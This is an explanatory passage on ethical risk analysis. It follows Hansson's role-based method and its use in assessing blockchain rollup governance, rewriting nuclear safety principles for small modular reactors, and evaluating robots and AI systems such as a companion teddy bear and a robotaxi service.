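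Experts also influence a decision through the standard of proof they apply. Hansson argues that evidence of danger can be too weak for a scientific textbook but strong enough to justify changing how a factory uses a chemical. A toxicologist who tells the cooperative only what science has established leaves out suspicions the neighbors would want to know about. Hansson sees wide disagreement between experts and the public as a failure in how society divides intellectual work, not necessarily as the public's fault. An analyst should therefore ask who chose the expert, whether the neighbors can get a second opinion, and who pays the expert, since an expert whose income depends on the incinerator is also a beneficiary.

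Journalists matter mainly because people exposed to a risk may have no other source of information. If the local newspaper prints the cooperative's estimate without asking what it is based on, the neighbors may agree to something they would otherwise have refused. Exaggerated reports can also do harm by frightening people into rejecting an offer that would have left them better off.

### When the analyses disagree

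Suppose a filter costing $150,000 a year would remove the danger completely. Under collectivist weighing, the filter is not justified, because it costs more than the $100,000 of risk it prevents. The $119 payments would satisfy distributional analysis for less money. Rights analysis seems to favor the filter, which would end the exposure at a cost of $1.50 per member. But if the neighbors really do value the risk at $100 a year, most of them would rather have the $119, and overruling them to protect their rights would be paternalistic. Power analysis would leave the choice to the neighbors, but it does not settle what should happen if they disagree.

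Hansson's abstract does not rank the four analyses. Ishmaev and colleagues work through all four but do not have to choose between them, because in their case all four count against much the same arrangements. Hansson's fifth rule settles some conflicts. It requires both an advantage for the exposed person and an equitable system, so even a large total benefit cannot make up for the lack of either. However, the rule does not mention power, and it gives no basis for choosing between the filter and the payments if both would make the system equitable.

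Selgelid (2016) combines criteria differently in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health on the ethics of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Selgelid uses eight principles, including justice and democratic governance, and treats none of them as a condition that a study must meet. A study does better or worse on each, and its overall place on a spectrum shows how acceptable it is. Under this approach, the incinerator's large benefits could partly make up for its unfairness, which Hansson's rule does not allow. It avoids forbidding a project over one small defect, but leaves the weight of each principle to judgment.

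Assigning numerical weights would not remove the need for judgment. Van de Poel tests this with an imaginary government choosing between no lockdown, a partial one and a full one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government has 30% confidence in utilitarianism, 50% in a theory of social justice and 20% in libertarianism, and each option is scored under each theory. Multiplying the scores by the confidence levels and adding the results gives 26 for no lockdown, 26 for a partial one and 31 for a full one. But when van de Poel replaces the scores with simple rankings, the partial lockdown wins, and if the government picks the option whose worst score is least bad, it chooses no lockdown. The result depends on the formula, even though the theories and confidence levels stay the same.

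Van de Poel also objects that a score is a poor justification. People who lose their freedom or bear a risk are entitled to reasons, and a number doesn't provide them. He recommends deliberation that treats the theories as sources of different reasons, all of which may be relevant, and adjusts principles and judgments until they fit together. This suits eRA, whose third step is already a deliberation, but two careful groups using it may reach different decisions about the same incinerator.

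Van de Poel recommends hypothetical retrospection, a procedure of Hansson's own, as one way to organize such a deliberation. The decision-maker imagines several ways things could turn out and asks whether the decision would still be defensible in each. The members would have to imagine explaining to the family of a neighbor who died from the fumes why they did not spend $1.50 each on a filter. They would also have to imagine that nobody has died from the fumes in fifty years, and that the neighbors, who had wanted the money instead, are asking why the cooperative bought a filter. The procedure may leave more than one defensible option, or none.

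## Applications to blockchains, nuclear reactors and AI

Unlike the imaginary incinerator, a new technology has no known death rate or known saving for each member. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, explains that ethicists study such technologies anyway because engineers can still change the design early on, whereas fundamental changes are very hard once companies have spent billions on it. At that early stage, however, ethicists have only speculative information about products, uses and effects. Brey therefore thinks that ethical risk analysis necessarily depends on projections of the future, and that people will often dispute its figures.

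Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand recommend eRA for untested reactors for nearly the opposite reason, that it does not require precise figures. Each view fits a different part of the method. A company planning a plant usually knows who will own it, who will live beside it and who must approve it, so an analyst can assign roles and look for bad combinations of them before anyone has estimated the chance of an accident. But weighing a person's risks against that same person's benefits requires at least a rough probability.

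### Who controls a rollup

Ethereum can process only a few dozen transactions per second, and its fees rise when it is busy. A rollup executes transactions elsewhere, bundles them and posts a compressed record to Ethereum. Users deposit money in a program on Ethereum, called a smart contract, and receive an equivalent balance on the rollup. Getting the money back depends on three things that the operators often control:

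- The sequencer puts transactions in order and bundles them. If it stops, so does the rollup.
- The proposer publishes an updated summary of the rollup's balances on Ethereum. Without a new summary, withdrawals can freeze.
- The upgrade keys let their holders replace the contract's code, including the rules for withdrawals.

To find out how commonly users depend on operators in this way, Ishmaev and colleagues downloaded data on 129 projects in July 2025 from L2BEAT, a website that tracks the risks of such systems. The 129 include projects that L2BEAT lists under "Other" rather than under either main type of rollup.

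| Condition | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instant upgrades, with no time for users to leave | 111 | 86.0% |
| Withdrawals freeze if the approved proposers fail | 65 | 50.4% |
| Some of the data needed to check balances is not on Ethereum | 35 | 27.1% |
| Nothing prevents a false summary of balances | 32 | 24.8% |
| Users cannot get a transaction through if the sequencer fails or censors them | 17 | 13.2% |

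They also compiled a list of 32 incidents between June 2022 and August 2025. Sequencer disruptions account for 19, or 59.4%. Another six were problems with withdrawals or transfers, four were security flaws or attacks, and three were cases of censorship or of users failing to force a transaction through. Two outages of the rollup Base on the same day in September 2023 may be a single event, but removing one would barely change the share of sequencer disruptions.

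The two sets of figures do not match well. Sequencer trouble dominates the incidents, yet only 13.2% of projects lack a way around a failed sequencer. Ishmaev and colleagues explain that L2BEAT records whether a workaround exists, not whether an ordinary user could manage it during an outage. Instant upgrades are possible in almost all projects but account for few recorded incidents. Ishmaev and colleagues still give them high priority because users could lose everything to a malicious or careless upgrade before they could withdraw.

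Ranking hazards by expected loss would require knowing how likely such an upgrade is. Ishmaev and colleagues instead base their argument on people's roles, in which a small group that collects fees can impose a new risk on people who never agreed to it and cannot escape it. This is a good reason to want a safeguard, but it does not show how much the safeguard is worth.

### Thirty days to leave

Their main remedy for instant upgrades is a delay of at least 30 days before any non-emergency change to withdrawals, balance checks or data availability, during which users could leave under the old rules. Some rollups accept a summary of balances unless someone challenges it within about a week, so 30 days covers several rounds of challenges and gives outsiders time to review the new code.

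The delay has a drawback, because a team sometimes needs to repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. A rollup's security council is a small committee that can change the rollup's contracts quickly. The list of incidents includes an emergency upgrade by the security council of the rollup Scroll in May 2025. In June 2024, the rollup Linea halted its network in response to an attack on Velocore, an exchange that ran on it. Both actions may well have protected users, but users had no say in either.

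Ishmaev and colleagues therefore allow an exception for bugs that anyone can verify from the public record, and want the conditions for emergency powers written into the contracts. A flaw only the developers have noticed would be hard to fit into this exception, since proving it in public would also reveal it to attackers.

An exit window lets users leave but does not make them decision-makers, and it is of little use if withdrawals freeze during the same month. Ishmaev and colleagues therefore also recommend escape routes that operators cannot switch off, and want anyone to be able to submit the proofs that withdrawals require. The right to leave also helps some users more than others, because large institutions often have the contacts and expertise to withdraw before trouble starts, while an ordinary user may not hear of an upgrade at all.

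### What the rollup figures can support

The comparison with incidents, which Ishmaev and colleagues call "external validation", validates their list of hazards more than it validates eRA. L2BEAT had already flagged all five conditions, and an engineer could count them without assigning anyone a role. The figures show that the conditions are common. To test eRA, researchers could give the same rollups to several teams, some using eRA and some not, then compare the problems they found and check whether the teams using eRA agreed on the roles.

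They might not agree, because whether a user counts as a beneficiary or as merely exposed to the risk depends on how large the benefit is. Suppose somebody keeps $5,000 on a rollup for a year with a 1 in 500 chance of losing all of it, an expected loss of $10. If each transaction costs 50 cents less than on Ethereum, a person who makes 100 transactions saves $50 and comes out ahead, but a person who makes five saves only $2.50, which is less than the expected loss.

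The 1 in 500 figure is invented, and the study contains no real one to replace it. An analyst needs such a probability to decide whether a small benefit counts, so the role map does not avoid probabilities entirely. The case for the exit window does not depend on that decision, because frequent and occasional users both lack a say in upgrades and could both use the time to leave. The decision matters more for judging whether users deserve compensation, or whether a company should encourage people to move their savings to a rollup for a few cheap payments.

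### Rewriting the nuclear safety principles

A small modular reactor is a nuclear reactor built as a unit in a factory and shipped to its site. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand cite a 2024 count of 98 designs, of which five were under construction and two, in China and Russia, were operating. Small reactors raise questions that rarely come up with large ones. A country may buy one from a manufacturer that works under different safety rules. Thieves could seize a whole reactor module on the road or at sea. A data center company could own a nuclear plant, and it would be unclear how much information the company owed the public.

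The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear cooperation, published ten fundamental safety principles in 2006. They apply to everything from power stations to medical equipment, and most state what must happen without naming who must do it. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand rewrote all ten using the seven questions from 2007.

The IAEA's first principle gives the prime responsibility for safety to whoever is responsible for the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. The new version gives it to whoever "benefits from and decides to initiate" that activity. These are much the same people as those in field 2 of the rollup study, who gain from a risk and control it.

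Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand apply the new wording to Indonesia, which has no commercial nuclear plants. One option there is a molten-salt reactor from ThorCon, a Singapore-based company. Nobody has yet built this kind of reactor commercially. Policymakers and manufacturers have mostly discussed the plans between themselves. Prime responsibility might belong to ThorCon, the local government or the national energy assembly, and Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand want the parties to settle who holds it before an accident happens.

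That is sensible advice, but the new wording does not settle who is responsible. ThorCon would benefit most directly, while public bodies would make many of the decisions. The IAEA's system at least assigns primary responsibility to the license holder by default. Under the new wording, a company could argue that the government should share the blame because it also benefited and made decisions.

The fourth principle changes more. The IAEA says that nuclear facilities "must yield an overall benefit", which is collectivist weighing. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand instead require a benefit, in money or in kind, for people near the facility who are exposed to its risks. They suggest that in Indonesia, where cheap coal dominates the grid, this benefit could include a steadier supply of electricity and cleaner air.

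This moves toward individualist weighing but falls well short of it. The wording requires that the neighbors receive something, but not that it outweigh their risk. The incinerator's owners would have met such a requirement by paying each neighbor one dollar a year for a risk worth $100. The wording also covers only people near the plant, although transporting modules and fuel would expose people along the route who don't live near any reactor.

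Four of the other eight rewritten principles name who must act. Governments and companies must provide the highest level of safety, policymakers and the industry must protect future generations, businesses must take the lead in preventing accidents, and nuclear companies must prepare for emergencies. But naming a responsible party can help very little, as the last of these principles illustrates. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Japanese government had to help the plant's owner pay for compensation and decommissioning. Taxpayers were therefore among the risk-exposed, at least financially, and an analyst who looked only at radiation would have missed them.

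The tenth principle now requires that protective action against existing radiation not expose anyone to further risk, especially the most vulnerable. Read literally, this could forbid a cleanup, because the workers who remove contaminated soil receive some radiation themselves.

### Roles and institutions

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand criticize their own approach for overlooking institutions, meaning the rules, norms and habits within which people act. France and Germany have very different nuclear policies, for cultural as well as political reasons. The French state owns about 80% of Framatome, a major nuclear company, and the utility that runs the country's reactors, while many companies run reactors in the United States. The effects of telling residents about a risk also depend on how the information reaches them and whether they can act on it.

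eRA can cover part of this. An analyst can record that a state both owns reactors and decides on them, which is the kind of combination the second step is meant to identify. The third step in Hansson's 2018 version also includes power analysis, which the seven questions lack. Ishmaev and colleagues used power analysis to examine committees, default settings and the gap between official and actual control, all institutional matters. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the 2007 model than to the later method.

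But power analysis only identifies who can act, which is not enough to predict how they are likely to act. Two regulators with the same legal powers would look the same in a role table, even though one may be used to challenging companies and the other to deferring to them. A reactor also runs for decades, through changes of government and ownership, so an analysis made when Indonesia licensed its first reactor would have to be repeated several times during the reactor's life.

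### Similar names in robotics and AI

Several methods for AI have almost the same name as eRA but work differently. For example, *ff4ERA* (2025) presents a framework for "Ethical Risk Assessment" that uses fuzzy logic, a mathematics of partial truth, to score and rank ethical risks so that artificial agents can choose between actions. Hansson's third step is a deliberation that does not produce a score.

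A better-known Ethical Risk Assessment comes from the British standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. It lists 20 ethical hazards, such as deception, addiction and loss of employment. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, demonstrate the procedure on an imaginary robot teddy bear that recognizes a child's face, chats through an internet connection and lets parents watch and listen remotely. For each hazard they describe the risk, rate it high, medium or low, and propose a remedy. The child may come to believe that the bear has feelings for her, so designers should keep it from using language that suggests them. The parents may rely too heavily on the childminding function. Winfield and Winkle consider this risk so serious that they suggest removing the function.

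Winfield and Winkle do not assign roles. They note that the child may confide in the bear without knowing that her parents are listening, and recommend making it obvious when they are. An eRA would add that the parents choose the surveillance and benefit from it, while the child loses privacy and cannot switch it off, even if she knows they are listening. The two methods could work well together, with the robot standard used to identify hazards and eRA to identify who faces them and who controls them.

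Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, object that the standard's definition of ethical risk covers only harms. Reckless driving can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt, like Hansson's brick on the empty pavement. They define an ethical risk of an AI system as the possibility that someone connected with it will fail in a responsibility to someone else. To find those responsibilities, they assign Hansson's three roles to the people involved with two systems, a robotaxi service and a generative AI that designs surgical tools for individual patients.

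In the surgical case, the developer decides how the AI works and benefits from it. Surgeons and patients also benefit, but they face the risk of a bad design, as does the technician who prints the tool. This sorting again depends on judgment. The technician is presumably paid, and so benefits too. The surgeon has no control over the software but decides whether to use the tool on a patient. Roles seem to belong to particular decisions rather than to a whole system, so an analyst may need one table for building the AI and another for using it.

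Douglas and colleagues also give an example of a company taking on exposure to risk. Microsoft promised to pay customers' legal costs if material they made with some of its AI tools infringed copyright. Microsoft decides how the tools work and now bears part of the risk, which gives it a reason to reduce that risk.

### An argument for deploying a robotaxi

Safety engineers in some industries must present an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Britain adopted the practice for its offshore industry after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend assurance cases from safety to ethics in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. An ethics assurance case must establish that nobody affected by an AI system could reasonably reject the decision to deploy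 it.

Porter and colleagues use the example of an imaginary robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station. The developers draw up three tables of each group's benefits, its remaining risks and the limits on its autonomy. They then eliminate problematic role combinations, an idea from Hansson's 2018 article. No group may bear only risk, anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation, and the service must not unduly limit the autonomy of anyone at risk. Taxi drivers who may lose their jobs, for instance, must get some benefit or meaningful compensation. Next, the developers check that the service does not deepen existing inequalities. Finally, a mixed team and the affected groups, or their representatives, try to agree on the distribution.

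Porter and colleagues' approach is stricter than eRA in one way. Ishmaev and colleagues treat a problematic combination as a reason for closer examination, but Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that a system should not go into use until the developers have removed any such combination. Their approach is weaker in another way, because it considers groups rather than individuals. Pedestrians as a group may benefit from cleaner air, while for one pedestrian with poor eyesight, the danger from the cars outweighs that benefit.

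Porter and colleagues also replace Hansson's decision-maker role with the person whose autonomy is at risk, so they have no table of who decides. They see a danger that companies with "the deepest pockets" will dominate the final discussion, and recommend including an independent party such as an ethicist. But a list of decision-makers would show that problem at the start, before the companies had drawn up the tables.

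The difference matters for people who share the road with robotaxis. In October 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just struck. Under Porter and colleagues' first two rules, the company could satisfy pedestrians with enough benefits or compensation. Douglas and colleagues, who draw on Maheshwari and Nyholm's work on arbitrary power, would not consider that enough. Passengers choose to ride, but other road users can keep the cars off their streets only by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic law limits what the company may decide about the risks they face. A license that the city could withdraw would help on both accounts, because it would limit the company's power and because Porter and colleagues accept consent from a trustworthy regulator where asking each person is not feasible.
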